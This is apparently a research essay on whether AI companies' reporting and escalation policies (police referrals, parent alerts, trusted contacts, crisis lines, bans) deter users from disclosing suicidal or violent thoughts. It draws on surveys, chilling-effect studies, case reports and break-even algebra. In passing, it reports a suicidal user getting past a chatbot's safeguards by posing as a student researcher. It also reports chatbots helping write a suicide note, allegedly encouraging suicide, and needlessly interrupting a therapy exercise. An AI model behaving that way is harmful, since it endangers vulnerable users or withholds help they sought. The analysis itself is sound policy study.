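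The larger count may be much too high. In a check against human reviewers, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of conversations that were not about mental health. At that rate, mistakes alone would produce about 31,000 flagged conversations in the full collection, slightly more than the total it actually flagged. The error rate in the full collection must therefore have been lower, but the check covered only 370 conversations and can't establish how much lower.

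Neither count measures disclosures of suicidal thoughts, and neither can be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of users, not conversations. WildChat's users were also unusual because they got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing that researchers could collect and publish their chats. Someone with a suicide plan had an obvious reason to use a different service, so private disclosures may be rarer in WildChat than in ordinary use.

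*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. In the survey, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody that they did so, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent or doctor.

An alert to a parent could thus reveal two secrets, the teenager's suicidal thoughts and their use of a chatbot to discuss them. But the survey measured whether young people had told anyone about using a chatbot, not whether they had told anyone about their distress. Those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have used a chatbot for advice (27.7%), so many of them evidently confide in both.

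### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, killed herself in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by the previous November she had used the word "depression". But according to her mother, Laura Reiley, none of her parents, her best friend or her therapist knew she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry.

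People who want AI companies to escalate more can point out that only ChatGPT had received information that might have saved Rottenberg. Reiley believes the chatbot made it easier for her daughter not to open up to anyone else, and wrote in a New York Times essay that it helped Rottenberg "build a black box" that hid the severity of her distress from people around her. ChatGPT had advised Rottenberg to get professional help, confide in people she loved and make a safety plan, and had mentioned the 988 crisis line. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained human.

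Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, draws a different lesson in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025). At 25, decades before ChatGPT, Freedenthal wrote a suicide note assuring her parents that they could not have known, because she had hidden it on purpose. She predicts that if ChatGPT starts notifying the police, hotline staff or other people, "far fewer suicidal people will confide in it". She thinks confiding in a chatbot that responds well is better than being entirely alone with suicidal thoughts.

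Both arguments depend on what Rottenberg would have done under a different policy. If she hadn't known about the policy, an alert might have reached her parents in time. If she had known, she might have hidden her thoughts from ChatGPT as she hid them from her therapist. Her family would then have known no more than they did, and ChatGPT would not have advised her to seek help or helped her write her suicide note, both of which it did.

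Fear of being sent to hospital doesn't seem to explain all of her silence, since she also kept her suicidal thoughts from a close friend who could not have committed her. OpenAI introduced its trusted contact feature more than a year after her death, and it would have helped only if she had been willing to name someone.

Cases like this one become known because somebody died, but nobody hears about a person who confides in a chatbot, survives the crisis and never mentions it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, cites research in which 3% of adult students who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. It also warns that young people who get sympathy from a chatbot may believe they are getting enough help and put off telling a parent or a professional. Both effects are plausible, but we can't tell from the students' answers what would have happened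 without the companion.

Chatbots could do more to find out why someone will not talk to another person. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Every chatbot recommended outside help after the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. But when the user refused, the chatbots asked what was stopping them in only 2.0% of the replies that still urged outside help. A user who is afraid of the police would seldom be invited to say so or told what a crisis line would actually do.

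### What people did after learning of surveillance

The best-known evidence that monitoring changes online behaviour comes from studies of Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013. The revelations created a natural experiment because they changed people's beliefs about who was watching but should not have much affected their curiosity about terrorism or illness.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, taken from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. It used an *interrupted time series*, which fits a trend to the months before an event and tests whether the figures jump or change direction afterwards. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend became a falling one.

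In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker used Google Trends to track the relative popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government, and how personally sensitive it was. After June 2013, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble fell by a few per cent compared with other terms. In the United States the fall was mainly in those searches, while in other countries searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

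Marthews and Tucker's study is the stronger of the two on this point because it compares search terms, and a general change in how much people use Google would affect every term. Other news could have affected the results of both studies, though. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led many people to read about bombs and terrorism, so interest would have declined by the summer even if Snowden had said nothing. Neither study followed individuals, so some of the missing readers and searchers may have moved to a service they trusted more.

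Applying these figures to AI assistants would be a mistake. Most people who look up the Taliban are curious and lose little by not doing so, while a person who wants to talk about suicide may badly need to. That would make the effect on chatbots smaller. But Wikipedia readers had only a vague idea that an agency might record their visits, whereas ChatGPT and Claude users can read about named people whom the police arrested after a company reported their chats. That would make the effect larger. The two studies are good evidence that publicity about monitoring can deter lawful behaviour, but they don't reliably show how often it would deter people from disclosing risk.

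### What chatbot users believe about privacy

Knowing about monitoring can change people's behaviour only if they keep it in mind while they type, and a chatbot that seems to understand them may make that difficult. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced a chatbot as empathetic. Most didn't believe that it could care about them as a person would, but they said its detailed understanding and useful answers had led them to reveal more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. A reminder that the chatbot is only a machine would therefore probably not have made them more guarded.

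Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents rated openness about the limits of privacy at 4.34 out of 5 in importance, second among seven qualities and ahead of emotional warmth. Yet some had used chatbots that promised them confidentiality, which no chatbot can provide if its maker reviews flagged conversations. The more often respondents had received such promises, the more heavily they tended to rely on AI. A false promise may therefore encourage disclosure while the user believes it, but an unexpected police visit could then deter that person from confiding in anyone again.

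One experiment suggests that people don't always protect their privacy when they have the chance. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a mildly embarrassing subject. One group could not edit their answers, a second could edit the transcript afterwards, and a third could edit it with software that highlighted names, places and other identifying details. The highlighting led people to remove more of these details without making their answers less relevant or clear. Some people who edited without it added personal information.

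Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, although the groups protected themselves to different degrees, so surveys that ask users how private they feel could miss a change in what they reveal. The study also suggests that people who are warned may still disclose the substance and leave out whatever identifies them. Leaving out those details gives less protection to someone logged into ChatGPT under their own name, and an ambulance can't find a suicidal user who leaves out their location.

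None of these three studies measured whether people disclose less risk to a chatbot after learning that an employee may read the conversation or call the police. Li and colleagues studied a topic that was not dangerous and did not warn participants about reports to the authorities. Gratch and colleagues told participants about a human listener but measured fear of judgment. Varadarajan and colleagues asked about real suicidal thoughts but did not vary what people believed about monitoring.

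Two readers' comments under Freedenthal's post show how differently people might react. One wrote that if ChatGPT started notifying people, they would switch to a more private service or run a model on their own computer, which they considered fairly easy. Another, who still wanted to die, didn't want to tell a chatbot this without knowing what it would do with the information, and pointed out that not everyone can run a private model. This second reader might not disclose at all.

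## What does this evidence predict for AI assistants?

Police referrals and alerts to parents will probably make some users disclose less, while displaying a crisis line should make little difference. The clinical evidence is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size, because assistants differ from therapists in ways that could make a reporting policy deter more or fewer people.

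### How an assistant differs from a therapist

| Feature | Therapist | AI assistant | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted relationship | Knows the client and can explain a report | Sounds caring, but a stranger at the company decides | Weaker during the chat, stronger after an escalation |
| Duty of confidentiality | Yes, with stated exceptions | None | Stronger |
| Clarity of the rule | Can explain it and answer questions | Companies don't publish the deciding facts | Stronger |
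| Stored transcripts | Notes that summarise the session | The user's exact words | Stronger |
| Ease of switching | Finding another therapist can take weeks | Opening another app takes a minute | More people leave, but fewer fall silent |
| Number of people screened | One therapist's clients | More than a billion ChatGPT users | Weaker through low odds, stronger through publicity |

Most therapeutic relationships survived a child abuse report, perhaps partly because a therapist can explain the report to the client and see them again the next week. A ChatGPT user has no such relationship with the employee who reads a flagged chat. But rapport with the chatbot may make users forget the policy during a chat. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) predicts that people will tell chatbots more as they grow comfortable with them. It also describes "privacy fatigue",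 in which people tire of protecting their privacy and stop trying.

Doctors who report a patient still owe that patient privacy, good care and informed consent. KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) argues that these duties help make it safe to confide in a doctor, and that none of them applies to a chatbot. Many chatbot users talk as though they had these protections even though they don't have them, so a report could still feel like a betrayal.

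A client can ask a therapist what would happen if they admitted to owning a gun, but a chatbot asked the same question may make up an answer. Register and colleagues suggest that people who can't judge how readily an AI therapist would report them may share less with it. The difference between therapists and chatbots would probably have been smaller in the 1980s, when only about a fifth of Californian therapists always explained that they might have to disclose something.

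People other than the police can also obtain stored transcripts. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes four ways a conversation can get out: the company refers it, the government demands it, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or a hacker steals it. In December 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, mostly from people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A mother going through a divorce might reasonably worry that her husband's lawyer will read what she wrote about suicide. The reporting policy doesn't cause that worry, since she would have it even if OpenAI never reported anyone. But news of a referral could remind her that the company keeps her conversations.

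An average user's chance of being referred to the police is tiny, which should reassure anyone who knows it. But screening so many people also regularly leads to arrests that the news can report. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, expects a substantial number of false positives, because there are so many users and violent talk is so common online.

A user who knows about a reporting policy probably has more reason to hold back than a therapy client does. The total effect on disclosure could still be smaller than in therapy if most users never think about the policy.

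### Predictions for each kind of escalation

The confidence levels below refer to the direction of each effect.

| Escalation | Predicted effect on disclosure | Confidence | Main clinical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police referral of threats | Fewer people disclose violent thoughts or past violence | Moderate | Abusers at a Maryland clinic stopped disclosing once psychiatrists had to report them |
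| Alerts to parents | Fewer teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Fairly high | In a randomised trial, teenagers were more willing to return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality than to one who stated exceptions |
| Alerts to a contact the user chose | Little change | Low | Nearly half of clients who hid suicidal thoughts would be more honest only with less threat of hospital or more control over it |
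| Displaying a crisis line | Little change in first disclosures | Moderate | Most US adults said they would use 988, although many feared it would bring police |
| Ended chats and bans | Less disclosure to that assistant | Moderate | After *Tarasoff*, nearly half of Californian therapists avoided patients they thought dangerous |

**Police referrals.** Someone who tells ChatGPT that he sometimes imagines hitting his boss has much less to fear than the men at the Maryland clinic did, so such disclosures should fall much less than theirs did.

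Fear of being reported to the police may also spread to suicidal users. OpenAI apparently doesn't refer adults' self-harm cases to the police, but someone who has read about an arrest may not know that. Other users will disguise what they mean. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who had been suicidal, describes a writer who, while suicidal, got around a chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be a student doing research. A similar pretext could lead a reviewer to mistake a real threat for fiction.

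**Alerts to parents** will probably deter some teenagers from disclosing risk. This prediction deserves more confidence because the trial isolated the effect of confidentiality, and because many of the girls surveyed at Wisconsin clinics said they would stop or delay care if the clinic had to tell their parents. But the trial concerned an imaginary doctor and confidentiality in general, so we can't use it to estimate how many teenagers would hide suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT. Meta's policy of alerting parents in ambiguous cases should deter more teenagers than a policy limited to acute distress, if teenagers know how the policies differ.

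Alerts to a chosen contact should deter few people from disclosing risk, because anyone who dreads the alerts can choose not to name a contact. They could still deter some users who do name one. A woman might name her sister during a good month, then say nothing to the assistant in a bad one because she doesn't want her sister to worry. Other users may disclose more because they want someone to check on them. We don't know which group is larger.

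**Crisis lines.** When a chatbot gives a crisis line's number, the user still decides whether to call. In Varadarajan and colleagues' study, 97.9% of respondents who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support thought it should do so. The reply respondents preferred for a suicidal message acknowledged what the person had said before giving standard crisis resources.

A badly timed crisis referral may still discourage someone from continuing. In an example from *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), Google's Gemini interrupted a guided exercise about a traumatic memory to recommend emergency services in case the user felt unsafe. An AI judge criticised this for disrupting the therapy, although the paper warns that relying on a single AI judge is unreliable. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that people who got more generic or repetitive replies tended to report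 worse outcomes. In these cases users would stop because they felt brushed off, rather than because they feared a report.

Chatbots can also miss a cautious disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a chatbot treated "I wonder about death lately" as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources. If fear of escalation makes suicidal users speak more vaguely, fewer may see crisis resources.

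**Ended chats and bans** can stop disclosure even if the user isn't afraid, because the user can no longer talk to the assistant. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation may abandon someone in crisis. They cite Judd and colleagues (2025), who found that an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of suicide risk. A user whose chat was ended may also learn to avoid the words that ended it.

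Letting a conversation continue also has risks. Lior describes a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. If the allegations are true, ending those conversations might have protected him, even if he then disclosed less.

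### Which users should react most

People with a lot to lose from escalation should react most strongly. They include people who have harmed someone or fear they will, and teenagers with a violent parent. Suicidal people who have had a bad experience in hospital may also hold back. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the respondents at highest risk were the least keen on crisis resources or being handed off to a human.

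Abuse survivors could be especially reluctant to confide in a chatbot if they mistakenly believe it has to report abuse. An essay in The Nation (2025) argues that an anonymous AI tool can seem like the best place for a survivor to disclose abuse for the first time. US law doesn't generally require AI companies to report what a victim tells a chatbot, but a survivor who knows that teachers and nurses have to report abuse could easily assume that ChatGPT does too.

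Professionals whose jobs depend on a clean medical record are another group likely to be deterred. A pilot may tell a chatbot about depression, rather than a doctor, because the doctor would put it on record. If pilots come to think that the chatbot's maker might identify them to the authorities, they will have much less reason to choose the chatbot over a doctor.

A policy should have the least effect on people who disclose on impulse. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites interviews with 21 women who had experienced domestic abuse. Some chose when to tell a friend or relative, while others told someone without planning to, for instance because the person had noticed something was wrong. A user who starts by asking for help with a cover letter and ends up describing her husband's violence may not think about who else could read it.

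### Will users know about the policies?

The main objection to these predictions is that hardly anyone reads a privacy policy. Most of the 21 people in Cao and colleagues' interviews took no steps to protect their privacy when they talked to chatbots they found empathetic. A few did, for example by typing because they thought they would reveal too much if they spoke. If most users are as unguarded as the majority in these interviews, a new clause in a company's terms will barely change what they disclose.

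But people also learn about reporting policies from the news. OpenAI mentioned police referrals in the middle of a long blog post in August 2025, which soon drew angry reactions online. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes a public defender who worried about lawyers who use AI in criminal cases, and a software developer who thought OpenAI might already be sending chats to the government, although the policy OpenAI had announced was much narrower.

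People remember arrests more easily than blog posts. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two Anthropic referrals to police within six weeks. One was in Florida, and the other was in San Francisco, where a user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. The headline of Constantin's article on the Florida arrest repeated the sheriff's warning about anonymity but left out the alleged threat in that case.

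Publicity has not visibly reduced total chatbot use. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than a billion by September 2026. However, these figures would not show whether people had stopped telling ChatGPT about their violent thoughts while still using it for recipes and homework.

The objection is therefore probably right about the average user, who has never read the policy and has nothing reportable to say. It is weaker for people with something dangerous to disclose, who have more reason to look up the rules or remember a news story about them. Undocumented immigrants in Californian emergency departments, for example, had fewer mistaken fears about reporting than other patients. If chatbot users behave the same way, many of those whose disclosures the policy covers will know about it, even though few users overall do.

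### Moving to a private model

Someone who doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic can run an AI model on their own computer. If the model runs entirely on that machine, no company can read the conversation or report it. The model can still suggest a crisis line, but no human reviewer could contact a parent or friend.

For now, this option is easier for people with some technical skill and a good enough computer. Determined attackers may be more willing than most to make the effort, so a referral policy could miss some of the people it was meant to catch. A teenager using a school laptop is more likely to say nothing or to try another company's chatbot.

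Private chats are becoming easier to use, though. Christakis reports that in May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read a user's conversation with its AI. Users who want to avoid monitoring can switch to this mode without any technical skill, but Meta then can't intervene if they are in danger.

Whether displacement does harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Register and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist whose conversations no human can see might help people who would never confide in a human one. A private model that responds well is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise tell nobody, but it could be much worse for a suicidal user whose trusted contact would have visited that evening.

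### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to report most threats. Lior wants courts to consider a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff*. By Lior's count, 29 US states require therapists to act on certain threats and another 17 permit them to. The reasoning, as summarised in Fortune (2026), is that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it may have a legal duty to act.

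The duty Lior proposes would focus on conversations that software has already flagged as dangerous. Courts would decide case by case whether a company had to restrict the account, tell the authorities or alert an emergency contact. Lior thinks this would clarify what companies owe to users and potential victims. It would also let courts ask a familiar question, whether the company behaved reasonably, instead of whether a chatbot is a defective product.

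Lior also argues that a duty to warn would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because companies don't owe users the same confidentiality. This may be true in law, but a duty to warn could still reduce disclosure if many users treat their chats as private.

Lior acknowledges several other problems. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's reviewers may have less expertise. Many violent conversations name no victim, so it is unclear whom the company should warn. A broad duty could encourage more surveillance or tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn about a threat. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. It is less clear how they would treat a company that designed its chats to be unreadable in order to protect users' privacy.

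Christakis is more worried about how companies already make these decisions. They judge unusually intimate conversations by rules written for email, and the public knows almost nothing about their criteria or how often their decisions are wrong. OpenAI has since published a count of its referrals, but not an error rate. Unless companies disclose their criteria and error rates, a legal duty could increase the number of reports and leave users just as uncertain about what triggers one.

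Register and colleagues point out that an AI therapist could betray harmless clients by reporting too readily or leave people in danger by reporting too rarely. A duty to warn mainly discourages underreporting, because a murder victim's family can sue over a missing report, while someone who never disclosed a problem has no obvious claim. Nervous companies might well read a new duty too broadly, as many Californian therapists did after *Tarasoff*.

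Saltz and Leibowicz, who focus mainly on suicide, ask whether AI should break confidentiality when a user is in imminent danger, as clinicians may have to, but they leave the question open. They note that clinicians have enforceable duties and use structured methods to assess risk. Most AI systems, they add, lack information about a user's past suicide attempts, one of the strongest predictors of a future attempt.

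Lior's proposal may affect disclosure most through its suggestion that the duty could cover self-harm. Companies already report some threats of violence, so a narrow duty to warn potential victims might not change users' expectations much. Reporting suicidal users to the authorities would be a bigger change, and it would expose those users to the consequences that therapy clients most often gave as a reason for staying silent. Alerting an emergency contact should deter fewer people if users choose the contact freely. If companies required every adult to name one, the feature would be much less tolerable.

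### What might preserve disclosure

**Narrow, published criteria** should help people whose thoughts fall below the threshold for referral. Cheon and colleagues would limit most referrals to imminent threats against identifiable targets. They would have companies publish which facts decide a referral, such as whether the user has a weapon, but not how the detection software works.

Some attackers would read the criteria and leave out the relevant facts. But they can already guess what to leave out, and a vague rule also frightens people who would never attack anyone. Germany's Dunkelfeld project shows that people will admit to serious offences when therapists may break confidentiality only if there is an acute danger. Users would also need to believe the company, so Cheon and colleagues want each company to state whether a narrow safety notice overrides its broader privacy policy.

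**Telling the user first** works better for alerts than for police referrals. If ChatGPT tells a user that it may contact his sister, he can explain that he was quoting a song, or call her himself. But a frightened teenager might insist that she was joking, which would make her risk harder to judge. Warning a man that the police are coming could lead him to attack sooner, so Cheon and colleagues would wait until the danger has passed to tell him. Google and Meta already promise delayed notice for some emergency requests from governments, and they could extend it to their own referrals.

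**Consent to contacts** is the most promising feature for suicidal adults because it gives them some control over who finds out. It can't help people who have nobody they trust, but companies could let them name a professional or a volunteer service instead. No study has tested whether this would make people more willing to disclose.

**Barring the use of chats for punishment** would address the fear of prosecution, but only governments can impose such a ban. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge review the case before prosecutors use a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation alone. The judge could ask whether the referral met the criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond typing. They base the proposal on the US law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients, although there is little evidence that this law brings more people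 into treatment.

The proposal would protect someone who typed a threat but took no steps to carry it out. It would do little for a man who confessed to abusing a child, because prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of that crime under the ordinary rules. It also would not prevent a frightening police visit, and few users would know about such a technical rule.

Companies could also keep fewer conversations. Pfefferkorn points out in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that any company that stores readable data will eventually receive government requests for it. Google stopped storing Android users' location history after receiving many such requests. Deleting chats sooner would give users less to fear from courts and hackers, but reviewers would find it harder to tell a passing angry remark from a threat that has been building for weeks.

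## When would lost disclosures outweigh the harm that reporting prevents?

A reporting policy can deter some people from disclosing risk and still do good overall, if its reports prevent enough harm. The balance depends on how many disclosures a company escalates, how much harm each escalation prevents, and how much the assistant helps people just by answering them. With these three quantities, simple algebra gives the share of users the policy can deter before it does more harm than good. Nobody has good estimates of them, and reasonable guesses put that share anywhere from a few per cent to most users.

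### The break-even rule

Count harm in serious incidents, such as a death or a grave injury, and define four quantities:

- **q** is the share of disclosures that the company escalates.
- **b** is the number of incidents that an escalation averts on average, beyond what the assistant's reply would have averted anyway.
- **h** is the number that ordinary support averts after any disclosure, for instance by persuading someone to phone a friend.
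- **s** is the share of people who would have disclosed risk but fall silent because of the policy.

Without the policy, each disclosure averts h incidents. With it, only 1 − s of those people still disclose, but each disclosure now averts h + qb. The policy does net harm when

(1 − s)(h + qb) < h, which rearranges to s > qb / (qb + h).

As an invented example, let q = 0.02, b = 0.2 and h = 0.01, and suppose 1,000 people would disclose a risk if there were no policy. Ordinary support would avert 10 incidents. If the company escalates 20 of the cases and nobody stops disclosing, it averts another 4, for a total of 14. But if 286 people stop disclosing, the remaining 714 disclosures avert about 10 incidents, the same number as without the policy. The policy therefore breaks even when it deters about 29% of disclosures.

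This assumes that people who fall silent get no help. If they find half as much help elsewhere, from a friend or another chatbot, each lost disclosure does half as much harm and the break-even point rises to 44%.

False positives lower the break-even point. Suppose that 80% of the people the company escalates would never have harmed anyone, and that each of these mistakes does 0.05 times as much harm as a serious incident. The average benefit of an escalation falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16, and the break-even point falls to 24%. If each mistake does 0.25 times as much harm as a serious incident, the benefit disappears, and if it does more, the policy does net harm even if no one stops disclosing.

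The rule also assumes that dangerous people are no more likely than anyone else to stop disclosing, which is probably wrong. Suppose instead that 18 of the 20 people whose disclosures the company would have escalated stop disclosing. The two remaining escalations avert only 0.4 incidents, so losing 40 of 1,000 disclosures is enough to cancel the benefit. The break-even point drops from 29% to 4%, and the 18 dangerous people account for nearly half of those 40 lost disclosures.

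The tradeoff is worse if the 18 people who stay silent are also the ones ordinary support would have helped most. If an assistant's replies would have averted 0.1 incidents for each of them, their silence leads to 1.8 more incidents, while reporting prevents only 0.4. Something like this may have happened at the Maryland clinic when its patients stopped disclosing abuse.

### How often attackers reveal their plans

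Referrals can avert much harm only if dangerous people reveal something before they act, and many do. The National Threat Assessment Center's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) examined 173 attacks in the United States from 2016 to 2020, each of which killed or injured at least three people. The center is part of the US Secret Service. Of the 180 attackers:

| What the attacker did beforehand | Attackers | Share of all 180 |
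|---|---|---|
| Made threatening or otherwise concerning communications | 119 | 66% |
| Threatened to harm someone | 76 | 42% |
| Threatened the eventual target | 41 | 23% |
| Told the target or others where it would happen | 16 | 9% |
| Told the target or others when it would happen | 14 | 8% |

A company that waited for a named target, a place and a date would therefore miss most of these people. The center advises against waiting for that much detail, which supports OpenAI's decision to loosen its criteria after Tumbler Ridge. But the early responses it recommends include crisis programmes, social services and mental health treatment, with criminal justice only "if warranted", and an AI company that can call only the police has fewer options.

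Reports can also come too late to prevent an attack. Of the 119 attackers who made concerning communications, 44 made one on the day of the attack, some only minutes before it. A reviewer who reads a flagged chat several hours later would be too late to act on those warnings. But 65 of the 119 had first alarmed someone, or could have, more than two years earlier.

Assistants might also receive information that other people never see. Forty attackers left behind journals, videos, suicide notes or similar material that nobody had seen before the attack. Some people now use chatbots as a diary, so a company might read what an attacker would once have kept private, unless the attacker knows that the company is reading.

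A report doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop an attack. For 76 of the 180 attackers, someone had reported worrying behaviour to the police, a school, an employer or another party able to respond. In one case, according to lawyers for the family, a mother phoned the police about her son's new rifle several weeks before he allegedly killed 23 people at a superstore. The officer didn't ask for her son's name and told her that he owned the rifle legally. The study leaves out attacks that a report prevented, so it can't show how often reports succeed. In the center's earlier research on failed school plots, 82% of the plots were discovered because someone spoke up about what they had heard.

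None of these figures measures the chance that a person who makes a threat will carry it out. The researchers studied the past behavior of known attackers, while a company has to predict from messages who will attack. The National Threat Assessment Center writes that most people who behave in these ways will never commit such an attack.

### What happened after companies reported users

A Florida case from March 2026 is the best candidate for an attack that a referral averted. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) adds that he described waiting for her in a sports centre car park, shooting her if she rejected him and then killing himself. He also said he had sent her photographs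 of guns.

OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. His lawyer said he owned no guns, so nobody can be sure that he would have killed her. The referral may still have protected her from a frightening man, which counts toward b even if he would never have shot her.

The case of the Brazilian farmer is harder to assess. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi*, reports that the authorities released him because the investigation was running late, so his release doesn't show that they had decided he was harmless.

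A case in Strasbourg looks more like a false positive. According to Particle News, a French police tactical unit arrested a 37-year-old man in April after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted the French authorities, though it is unclear whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI. The police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing except ask a chatbot questions. He was then hospitalized against his will. These facts don't establish whether he was dangerous or a mentally ill man with no means of hurting anyone.

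Missed referrals matter too. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police. Preventing one attack of that size would outweigh many failed referrals. If one referral in 200 prevented eight deaths, that alone would make b 0.04. But the shooting happened about eight months after OpenAI suspended the account, so it isn't clear that a police visit would have prevented it.

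### When a report ends in hospital

A report can lead to suicidal people, and some violent ones, being hospitalized without their consent. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) found that in borderline cases this made people less safe, even in the short term.

The study took place in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When a relative, doctor or police officer believes someone is dangerous because of mental illness, the police take that person to an emergency department. A physician there must decide within two hours whether to hold them for up to five days. Simply comparing people who are held with people who are sent home would be misleading, because physicians try to hold the people in most danger.

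The researchers avoided this problem by using differences between physicians. Patients generally see whichever physician is free next, so whether they get a strict or a lenient one is close to random. Physicians near the lenient end held 64% of the people they evaluated, while those near the strict end held 93%. If patients who see strict physicians do worse afterwards, the extra hospital stays are the likely cause.

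This method measures the effect only on people whom some physicians would hold and others would release. These *judgment calls* made up about 43% of the 16,630 first evaluations in the study.

| Within three months of the evaluation | Judgment calls, if released | Judgment calls, if held |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors charged them with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| They died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

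Lost income and housing may explain part of the damage. Earnings fell by $1,128 in the quarter after the evaluation, about 19% of what employed patients had been making. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, the share who used one rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. There was little evidence in the data that patients overdosed because they had lost their tolerance for drugs in hospital.

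The results don't apply to people whom every physician would hold, such as someone who has just tried to kill herself and intends to try again. Physicians in Allegheny County also hold an unusually large share of patients, so borderline patients there may be less ill than those elsewhere. Among people referred by the police, hospitalization had no detectable effect on violent charges.

Still, the study matters a lot for where a company sets its threshold. When a company lowers it, the extra people it escalates are borderline cases. If they end up in hospital and react as the judgment-call patients in Pittsburgh did, each extra stay adds about 0.01 deaths. In that case b is negative for them, even if it is positive for clear emergencies. The lower threshold also gives more users a reason to keep quiet.

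Many reports would lead only to a *welfare check*, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe. There is no good estimate of how much harm these visits prevent, and they fail if officers can't find the person. Emanuel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because the officials who decide whether the police should bring someone in also vary in strictness, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of being brought in. They found no significant effect on violent charges or deaths, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or substantial harm, and they exclude cases that the police started themselves.

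### Why screening flags mostly harmless people

When software looks for something rare among a huge number of people, most of its flags are wrong, even if it is very accurate. Suppose that in one week 1,000 of an assistant's billion users reveal an attack they will attempt. This number is invented, and the true one could be much smaller. If the software flags 90% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 900 attackers and about a million harmless people, so about one flag in 1,100 would be right.

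In general, if r is the share of users who are dangerous, d is the share of them that the software detects and e is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)e).

When r is tiny, the error rate e affects how often flags are correct far more than the detection rate d does. Even if the software caught every attacker, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% instead would make about one in 112 correct.

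Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes. Rijo notes that OpenAI also consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. But suppose reviewers refer 90% of the flagged attackers and dismiss 99% of the false flags. They would refer 810 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, or about 12 harmless people for every attacker. For nine in ten referrals to be right, they would have to dismiss all but 90 of the million false flags.

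OpenAI actually made far fewer referrals, just over 200 in three months, which limits how many people it can have wrongly reported.

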